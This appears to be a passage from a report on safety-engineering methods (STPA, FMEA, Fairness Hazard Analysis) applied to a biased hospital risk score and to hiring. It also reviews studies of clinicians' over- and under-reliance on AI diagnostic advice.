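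There seems to be no published measurement of how biased such scores were in 2025 or 2026. Recent papers mostly reinterpret the original result, and not always accurately. *Introducing the Team Card* treats the bias as a fault in how the problem was defined, since a hospital has to decide whether it wants to cut costs or widen access to care. But the paper gives 200 million as the number of people affected by the disparities, when that figure is an estimate of how many people all such scores cover. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* says that Obermeyer's team limited its finding to one medical centre. The team in fact described the score as typical of the industry, and the manufacturer's national data supported that view.

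### STPA applied to the score

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that can arise even when every component works. It is based on Leveson's accident model from the early 2000s, which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, diagram who controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and ask what could cause them.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE. The following illustrative analysis of the risk score uses the published facts of the case and fills the gaps with plausible assumptions.

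A loss is the violation of something that a stakeholder values. This analysis has three:

- L1: a patient dies or becomes seriously ill when extra care could have prevented it
- L2: equally ill patients have unequal access to extra care
- L3: the hospital spends money on extra care for people who gain little from it

The analysis also covers two hazards. In H1, nobody considers a seriously ill patient for the programme, which can lead to L1 and L2. In H2, healthier patients fill the places while sicker ones go without, which can lead to all three losses. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "patients with the same score must be about equally ill, whatever their race".

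The second step is a diagram of controllers, the actions they take and the feedback they receive. A table can hold the same information.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer and hospital managers | Set the programme's goal, budget and thresholds | Spending and enrolment totals | Illness among people who did not enrol |
| Developer | Chooses the label and trains the model | Accuracy in predicting cost | Illness at each score level, by group |
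| Score | Flags patients above each threshold | Last year's insurance claims | Care that patients needed but did not get |
| Clinician | Recommends enrolment or not | Records of referred patients | A prompt about patients below the 55th percentile |
| Patient | Seeks care and reports symptoms | Advice and appointments | The score and the reason for it |

Whether a model counts as a controller can depend on how an organisation uses it. In one of the PHASE cases, a Dutch model warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The model only gives advice, but Rismani and colleagues treat it as a controller if the hospital requires doctors to act on its alerts. The risk score similarly advised doctors about patients above the 55th percentile, but it largely determined the decision for patients below that level, because nothing prompted doctors to consider them.

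In the third step, analysts ask whether each control action could be unsafe if someone leaves it out, takes it wrongly, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or too late. A complete description names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard:

- The developer provides a model trained on total cost when patients have unequal access to care (H1, H2).
- The score does not flag a patient who is seriously ill but has had little treatment (H1).
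- The score flags a patient too late, after an emergency admission has raised the patient's costs (H1).
- Managers end a patient's extra care too soon because spending has fallen, when the patient has only stopped coming to appointments (H1).

The last step is to find causes. Many are flaws in a controller's "process model", its representation of what it controls. The commentary on AI health literacy suggests that data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians may have had gaps in their knowledge. The table lists constraints derived from such gaps.

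| Causal scenario | Constraint | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer believes that low spending means low need | Average illness at each threshold differs by no more than 5% between groups | Developer, before release |
| Compliance staff check only whether the score predicts cost | Every audit includes a measure of health that does not depend on spending | Hospital |
| A clinician takes a low score as a sign of good health | The screen states what the score predicts, and doctors can refer any patient | Hospital and developer |
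| Claims contain no trace of untreated illness | Staff examine a random sample of low-scoring patients each year | Insurer and hospital |

The 5% limit is invented, but the original score had a difference of 26% at the upper threshold and would have failed any reasonable limit. The random sample matters most in the long run, because without it the hospital would keep judging the score by records that leave out the people the score fails.

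### What FMEA would catch

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from components or the steps of a process. Analysts list what each part should do and how it could fail, then give each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The product is the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

Suppose claims from one clinic sometimes fail to reach the database. If analysts score this failure 6 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 3 for detection, its RPN is 72. The use of cost as the label might not be listed as a failure. If analysts define the model's function as "predict next year's cost", the model performs it well, so there is no failure to score. If they define it as "rank patients by need", then "ranks a sicker patient below a healthier one" is an obvious failure mode. It might score 8 for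 severity, 10 for occurrence and 9 for detection, which gives an RPN of 720.

| Fault | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| One clinic's claims are missing | Likely to find it | May find it, as a cause of a missed referral |
| The model predicts cost instead of need | Finds it only if the stated function is to rank by need | Likely to find it if unequal care is among the losses |
| Doctors get no prompt about low-scoring patients | Likely to miss it, because no component has failed | Likely to find it, as an unsafe omission |

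Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI systems because it comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. A wrong label affects every patient in the same position, so "occurrence" has no natural meaning. This is a good reason to distrust the RPN for such faults, but a weaker reason to stop listing failure modes. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends a version of FMEA for the steps of training, and an analyst who applied it to the step "choose the label" could have caught this fault.

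### Trials on social harm

Safety engineers developed FMEA and STPA for aircraft, power plants and similar systems, so applying them to social harm needs separate evidence. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people, from six companies, whose work included assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewer and participant then discussed each method for ten minutes, in alternating order.

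The participants strongly agreed that both methods would give useful structure to their work. Several pointed out that FMEA does not prompt analysts to think about the people around a system. They liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and losses, but worried that arrows for control and feedback would oversimplify social relationships.

Most of the obstacles were organizational. Companies reward product teams for launching products, ethics reviews can be optional, and reviewers may have no power to act on what they find. Participants also found STPA unfamiliar and wanted evidence that it worked before investing in it. None of them was an expert in safety engineering, so the interviews show that the methods appeal to practitioners, but not that they find hazards.

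The team's next study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), came closer to that question. It applied both methods to a text-to-image system. The team first ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems. The lead author then carried out six analyses, each taking 10 to 12 hours.

| Part of the system | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
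|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

FMEA and STPA had equal totals of 47, but their findings differed. Both showed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words, or words common in particular social groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. In the data stage, 12 of the 22 failure modes from FMEA had clear social or ethical implications, which is a reason not to dismiss the method.

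The same person led both analyses with the same information, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. Nobody knows how many hazards the system had, and the lists were deliberately incomplete. The trial therefore shows that both methods can find social hazards, but it doesn't show what share they find or whether acting on the results would reduce harm.

### Help from language models

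Sixty hours or more is a lot of time for a small software team to spend on an incomplete set of analyses. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose that language models do much of the listing while people make the important judgements. They tried this on an app that recommends walking trails, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that stronger ones have since replaced.

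They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model could process all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It also helped merge similar hazards into 50, while people supervised how broad each one should be. The model then suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard.

The researchers designed safeguards against poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent, which were three of the 50 hazards. They did not pursue the hazard most likely to injure somebody, that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions. The paper is an illustration, so they might choose differently for a real product. Still, their choice shows that identifying many hazards does not determine which ones deserve attention.

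The merging step could also remove hazards specific to small groups. "The score underestimates need" and "the score underestimates need in people who cannot reach a clinic" look like duplicates, but only the second indicates what to measure. The paper does not compare the model with human analysts or count the hazards that both missed. Testing a newer model on the hospital score would not provide this evidence, because the case is famous and probably appears in the model's training data. A fairer test would use a system whose faults investigators have found but not yet published.

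### Who is in the room

The results of both methods depend on who carries them out. In the 2022 interviews, practitioners raised this issue about their existing risk assessments. One said that an American team could not supply a global perspective. Another said that the right experts usually work outside the team and take time to find and brief.

In the PHASE study, for example, the analysis of the sepsis warning for premature babies lists four losses: death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation, and loss of privacy. It does not list unequal care for different groups of babies. An analyst considering death or injury could still identify unequal care by asking which babies the model is most likely to miss, but nothing on the list prompts that question. An analysis of the hospital score that used these four losses might also have overlooked the cost label.

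*No computation without representation* (2020) suggests that a more diverse team might have noticed the fault in the hospital score before anyone used it. This is plausible but untested. The whole industry used cost as a label, and the choice looked reasonable to actuaries, academic researchers and manufacturers. Community nurses, patients who had struggled to get appointments, and others who had seen illness go untreated would have been the most likely to object. They would also have needed someone to explain the label to them and a developer willing to change it.

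Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. This would at least show how much the results depend on the analyst. The 2023 trial could not show this because one person led every analysis. They also argue that writing down the losses first makes omissions visible, so outsiders can challenge them. But outsiders can do so only if they see the list, which a company may keep confidential.

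## Clinicians given wrong or biased AI advice

When an AI system only gives advice, a clinician makes the final decision and can correct its errors. A manufacturer may therefore count the clinician as a safeguard, much as SMIRK's developers counted on the driver to brake for a pedestrian the system missed. Researchers test this safeguard by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. Clinicians in these experiments accept many of the errors, including some they would probably have avoided on their own. Other studies show they also ignore a lot of good advice.

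### Mammograms with false suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on next steps. They believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

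| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got over half of the mammograms wrong when the AI suggested the wrong rating. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. But none of the groups simply copied the system, and readers gave a different rating about one time in five even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

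*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures to hospitals, because the tool was simulated and wrong unusually often. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment does not show how they would have rated the same images without one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that long experience makes anyone immune to wrong advice, but the experienced readers resisted it better in both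 studies.

### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested advice with a systematic bias, whereas the false suggestions in the mammogram study followed no pattern that would disadvantage a particular group of patients. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant received vignettes (written cases) about patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

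Two vignettes came without AI advice, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

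| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The heatmaps for the biased model highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. Jabbour told MDedge, in *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the prediction. The heatmaps improved accuracy with the biased model by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may help a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than without AI.

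Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. An 80-year-old with heart failure might receive antibiotics for pneumonia, and the doctor might stop looking for the real cause.

Suppose a model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points for patients under 80 and lowered it by 11.3 points for those 80 and older. If the older group made up 10% of patients, average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points.

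### Language models and trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

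Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course did not prevent automation bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

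*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that a model made by itself. The model, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

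The design can measure both kinds of mistaken reliance by limiting the analysis to questions where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| First answers | Decisions | Mistake | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | Physician did not adopt the right answer (under-reliance) | 61 (36%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | Physician gave up the right answer (over-reliance) | 17 (35%) |

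The two rates are almost the same. The physicians had only limited success in telling when CORA was right, but accuracy improved because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong in these disagreements.

CORA's citations sometimes misled physicians. Those who thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the quality of the citations at random. Still, the result suggests that a source about the right disease can make a wrong answer look verified even when it contains no evidence for that answer.

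### Good advice that goes unused

Under-reliance is easiest to see when a model outperforms the doctors it is supposed to help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians given access to GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than those with conventional resources. The model alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians with conventional resources had 74%. Access to GPT-4 may have made little difference because many participants had little experience with such models.

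*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same vignettes but made the model easier to work with. Seventy American physicians pasted each case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own assessment and could compare it with the physician's. Those who consulted it first scored 85% on average and those who answered first scored 82%, compared with 75% without AI. Neither group outscored the model alone. When physicians revised an earlier answer, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

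These gains are consistent with the experiments with planted errors. The physicians in Everett's study received mostly good advice, so trusting it usually helped. A hospital can't tell from the average gain how patients will fare when the advice is wrong.

### What the reviewer adds to a safety argument

A safety argument that relies on a human reviewer should use the share of the model's misses that the reviewer catches after seeing that the model reported nothing wrong. This share may differ from the reviewer's catch rate when working alone, because seeing the model's output can affect the review. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in one group and 2% in another, and a reviewer working alone misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that both would miss 2% of cases in the first group and 0.4% in the second, but this assumes that the reviewer still catches 80% of the model's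 misses after seeing its output.

| Share of the model's misses that the reviewer catches | Cases missed, first group | Cases missed, second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.6 points |
| 30% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 5.6 points |

As in the earlier example of the radiologist, if the reviewer catches the same share of the model's misses in both groups, a lower share widens the gap between their miss rates, but the first group's rate stays five times the second's. If the reviewer instead catches 30% of the model's misses in the first group and 80% in the second, the miss rates after review are 7% and 0.4%, and the ratio rises to 17.5. This could happen if the disease looks unusual in the first group, because the same images would then be difficult for both the model and the reviewer.

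Experiments could measure this difference directly. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes part of a suitable design. Its 50 physicians watched a patient with chest pain, who was randomly either a white man or a Black woman, and received AI advice after their first answer. Researchers could add deliberately wrong advice and compare how often physicians reject it for each patient.

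The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer accepts every correct alarm. If m is the model's miss rate, c the share of its misses that the reviewer catches and r the share of its correct alarms that the reviewer dismisses, then

final miss rate = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)r.

A sceptical reviewer who catches 80% of the misses but dismisses 10% of the correct alarms leaves 11% of cases undetected in the first group and 10.2% in the second. Both figures are higher than those for the trusting reviewer, who catches only 30% of the misses but dismisses no alarms. A manufacturer therefore has to measure both c and r, preferably for each group, before it can claim that human review reduces risk.

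It also can't safely take these figures from another product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Five radiology societies point out in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that a reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

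### Remedies

Explanations have had disappointing results in medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap of the important pixels raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than working it out alone. This may explain the disappointing results, since a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the prediction but not whether the patient has pneumonia.

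Showing clinicians the AI's uncertainty looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes. Three of the model's recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which cues helped.

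The traffic light was based on the average rating from three language models of different families. These models had a good chance of spotting errors that researchers had planted in another model's answer. But as with redundant networks trained on the same images, a bias that all the models share could still get a green light. Developers who want to use the traffic light against bias should test it separately for each patient group, on errors that the answering model makes on its own.

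Another remedy is to ask clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The advice was mostly good, so the trial was unlikely to show the benefit of resisting bad advice. Chanda's physicians also all answered first, and they still gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases where they disagreed with CORA and CORA was wrong.

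When the doctor answers first, the AI's advice can also become less independent if the model is given that answer. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the physician's view, but its list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had been given them, compared with 3% where it had not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 model variants on 61 published cases. Misleading input from a clinician made 14 of them significantly less likely to include the correct diagnosis. The doctor should therefore record an answer first, but the software should withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own.

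General warnings seem to offer weak protection. The physicians in Everett's study heard that the system could make mistakes, and the physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about its limits. Frequent warnings can also lose their effect. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, redesigned its AI assistant partly to avoid such alert fatigue.

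Inserting known errors into routine work could keep reviewers alert, but these experiments used planted errors only to measure reliance. Even if it did nothing for alertness, measuring how often reviewers catch errors would be useful to a hospital. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. For similar precision in each patient group, the hospital would need about 100 planted errors per group. It would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before it affected a patient's treatment.

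None of these trials varied the workload, so they provide no basis for choosing a limit on scans per hour. The radiologists in Dratsch's study read faster as the session went on, possibly because they were checking less or getting used to the software.

### Evidence from routine practice

Planted errors affected 30% to 50% of the test cases in these experiments, a much higher rate than in most clinical work. If 1% of patients in a screening programme have a disease and the model misses 10% of them, a reviewer who reads 50 scans a day will encounter one missed case every 20 working days on average. The reviewer may become less watchful over that time, and an hour-long experiment cannot measure by how much. Laboratory studies often include too many ill patients as well. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the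 mammograms came from women with cancer.

Doctors in practice can also examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, all of which may help them catch errors. But they may hesitate to overrule the AI because of a legal risk that doctors responding to a vignette don't face. Doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

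In practice, doctors also see what happens to their patients, but they may not learn much from it. Khusainov (2026), writing for the Russian site Medical Insider, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors. An AI system classified imaginary patients as more or less likely to respond to a new drug, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following wrong classifications even though the results contradicted them.

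The most direct field evidence comes from Penda's clinics, where a language model comments on the notes that clinicians enter. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. The model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes, so clinicians kept out only 42%. Some of the 67 may have matched what the clinician already intended, and a harmful note does not always lead to an injury. In 118 cases from the same records, the tool's advice led clinicians to remove risks from their first notes.

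Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found a great deal of under-reliance in a later randomised trial of the tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts, which the model issued when it classified the documented care as wrong or harmful. Experts rated 92% of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. The experts judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

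The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. However, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans.

Doctors do not always over-rely on AI advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial in real clinics, researchers could not tell apart the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the assessment, though they may also have made little use of it.

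No catch rates by patient group are reported for the harmful recommendations or the red alerts in Kenya. The randomised trial found no sign that the tool's effect on treatment failure varied with age or sex, but it recorded only 196 failures, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

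## Fairness Hazard Analysis of two recruitment processes

Like the clinicians in those experiments, recruiters who work from an AI system's ranking can correct its errors or accept them. But a bad hiring decision rarely injures anyone, so a conventional hazard analysis would not cover it. Fairness Hazard Analysis (FHA) therefore treats unfairness itself as a hazard. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) tried the method on an invented hiring process in *Fairness as a first-class requirement*, and later applied it to two real ones.

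### Preliminary hazard analysis and fairness debt

FHA is based on preliminary hazard analysis, which safety engineers carry out early in a project, often before a detailed design exists. Working from the top down, they describe the system, list conditions that could lead to harm, judge how severe and how likely the harm would be, and propose controls. They record the results in a table and update it as the design develops.

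Broccia and colleagues keep these steps but define a hazard as a situation or factor that threatens the fair treatment of individuals or groups. To find hazards, analysts check each part of the process for eight causes of bias: cognitive, societal, historical, requirements, design, training, model and testing bias. The list comes from *Software Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Freire and colleagues, 2024), a review of 39 studies.

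Fairness debt is modelled on technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. For example, a company that trains a ranking model on its past hiring decisions avoids the expense of collecting better data. The cost of removing the resulting bias is the principal, and the damage the bias does in the meantime is the interest. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) adds that the debt may be harder to repay after deployment, when its effects have spread into institutions and society.

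One weakness of the metaphor is that much of the burden of fairness debt falls on rejected applicants, whereas programmers bear much of the burden of technical debt themselves, through extra work. A company therefore has less reason to reduce its fairness debt. De Souza Santos and colleagues also do not say how to measure this debt.

### Steps and ratings

An analysis has five steps:

1. Model the process, the people and software in it, and what passes between them.
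2. Go through the process and list the fairness hazards.
3. For each hazard, describe the consequences, trace which later steps it can affect, and rate its impact and likelihood.
4. Define changes to the process that would prevent, detect or compensate for the unfairness.
5. Repeat the analysis when the process changes or new evidence appears.

Analysts rate each hazard's impact and likelihood, then combine the two ratings to find the risk. Impact has five levels, from "none", for differences in treatment that are intentional or justified, to "critical", for structural unfairness that breaches ethical, legal or organisational norms. Likelihood has four levels. A rare hazard occurs only in exceptional circumstances, a possible one arises occasionally under specific conditions, a likely one recurs with regular activities or decisions, and a systemic one comes from the rules or structure of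 the process itself.

| Likelihood | No impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | None | Low | Medium | Medium–high | High |
| Likely | None | Medium | Medium–high | High | High |
| Systemic | None | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

High and critical impact lead to the same risk in every row except "possible", so analysts who disagree about which of the two applies will usually get the same result. That may be good enough for a first overview, but an organisation that can make only a few changes would need finer ratings.

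### One hazard from cause to control

The invented process has four parts. Software extracts data from job descriptions and CVs, and an AI system ranks the candidates. A recruiter reads the ranking and the original CVs, then chooses whom to interview. An audit log stores the records. Real recruiters use similar tools. Aequitas' *Introduction and background*, from a European project on fair AI, describes one that compares candidates with a job's requirements and gives recruiters a ranked list.

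Three of the method's developers found eight hazards in this process. The seventh is a form of automation bias, although they label it confirmation bias.

| Entry | Hazard 7 |
|---|---|
| Place in the process | Human recruiter |
| Hazard | Recruiters rely too much on the AI ranking and disregard evidence against it |
| Example | A recruiter interviews only the top-ranked candidates |
| Causes | Cognitive bias and design bias |
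| Consequences | More bias from the ranking reaches the final choice, and accountability falls |
| Impact | High |
| Likelihood | Likely |
| Risk | High |
| Propagation | From the recruiter to the audit log |
| Controls | A second recruiter reviews the AI shortlist independently, and the two discuss any disagreement |

These controls may be less effective than they seem. Suppose the AI system ranks a good candidate too low, and each recruiter has a 30% chance of noticing. If the recruiters' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. But both see the same ranking and may overlook the same people, in which case the chance stays near 30%. They would also agree, so they would have nothing to discuss. One recruiter could instead judge the CVs before seeing the ranking. This would make the two judgements more independent, although the experiments with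 clinicians give mixed support for this order.

The analysts rated five of the eight risks as high and two as medium–high, so the ratings do little to help set priorities. One of the medium–high hazards, exclusionary wording in job descriptions, had moderate impact and possible likelihood, a combination that is only medium in the team's later matrix, shown above.

### Two focus groups and two employers

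Broccia and colleagues presented the method and the invented example to two focus groups of six academics each. Seven of the twelve had little or no expertise in fairness. Participants found the method clear and liked that it covered the whole process, not only the AI. They also thought the ratings were subjective, and one asked how analysts could detect biases they did not know about. The participants had watched a presentation but had not carried out an analysis, so their approval is weak evidence that the method works.

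The team then analysed recruitment at a European machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a school with about 150 employees within a Swiss public university. One director at the manufacturer and two human resources specialists at the school described their processes in two-hour interviews and corrected the researchers' written versions. Two researchers separately marked hazards on a printed diagram of each process and agreed on a final list.

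Neither employer used AI to rank candidates. AI appears in only four of the 29 listed hazards, always as a writing aid, for recruitment texts at both employers and for interview questions at the school. The real cases therefore test the method mainly on human decisions.

| Kind of hazard | Example | Manufacturer | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in oversight | Nobody checks that every step follows the procedure | 1 | 1 |
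| Unequal access to jobs | The company chooses an internal candidate without comparing others | 4 | 2 |
| Biased job description | The requirements fit a preferred candidate | 2 | 2 |
| Bias in AI-written text | A job advertisement repeats stereotypes | 1 | 2 |
| Unequal information | A candidate prepares with the same language model that wrote the interview questions | 1 | 1 |
| Subjective judgement | Reviewers favour people with familiar backgrounds | 3 | 1 |
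| Inconsistent procedure | Interviewers ask candidates different questions | 1 | 2 |
| Fatigue and order | Reviewers judge later applications differently | 1 | 1 |
| Presentation | The layout of a CV influences its reader | 1 | 0 |
| Choice of post | Those who define a new professorship favour their own subject | 0 | 1 |
| Group discussion | Senior members dominate the committee | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 15 | 14 |

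The hazards affected about 12 process elements at each organization. That is about 27% of the 45 activities and decision points in the manufacturer's diagram and 17% of the 70 in the school's. The manufacturer's percentage is higher because its diagram has fewer elements, so it does not show that the manufacturer's process is less fair.

The overlap between the two researchers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards they missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one analyst finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab/m*. At the manufacturer, the researchers had seven hazards in common, one found two more and the other found six more, so the estimate is 9 × 13/7, or 16.7. For the school, it is 9 × 11/6, or 16.5. Each estimate is about two more than the final list contains. The formula assumes that the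 analysts work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to spot. Some are surely more obvious than others, so the true number is probably higher. The school's staff named one concern that the researchers missed, about informal personnel arrangements outside the official process.

### The controls that employers accepted

The manufacturer's director considered most of the hazards realistic and most of the controls feasible, including independent review of job descriptions, explicit criteria for judging CVs, and checks for conflicts of interest. The clearest exception was a standard application form, which would stop CV layout from influencing reviewers. The director called the hazard of layout influencing reviewers "super realistic" but thought a form would clash with the company's personal approach to candidates.

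The school's staff corrected more of the analysis. For example, the researchers had written that nobody was explicitly responsible for overseeing recruitment, but a manager already did this for professorships. Many of the proposed controls, such as multiple reviewers and formal approvals, already existed. Staff liked the idea of collecting each committee member's assessment before the discussion, so that quieter members would have more influence. They expected difficulty scheduling large committees, reaching specialised recruitment networks and turning qualitative judgements into detailed criteria.

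Safety engineers would probably regard many of these controls as weak. *MIL-STD-882E*, a US military standard for system safety published in 2012, ranks controls in much the same order as IEC 61508, with signs, procedures and training at the bottom. Most of the controls for the two employers are procedures, such as scoring rubrics, extra reviews and written justifications. The standard application form, which the manufacturer turned down, is one of the few controls that could remove a hazard altogether, since reviewers cannot react to a layout that never varies.

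### How far unfairness resembles a hazard

Under *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers rate severity by death, injury, illness, environmental damage or financial loss. People can usually recognise an injury without agreeing on values, but analysts have to agree on what is fair before they can rate the impact of unfairness. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) describes measures of fairness as contestable and hard to achieve together. Laws such as the EU AI Act, which sets duties for hiring systems, settle part of the question, but employers still have to decide many things themselves.

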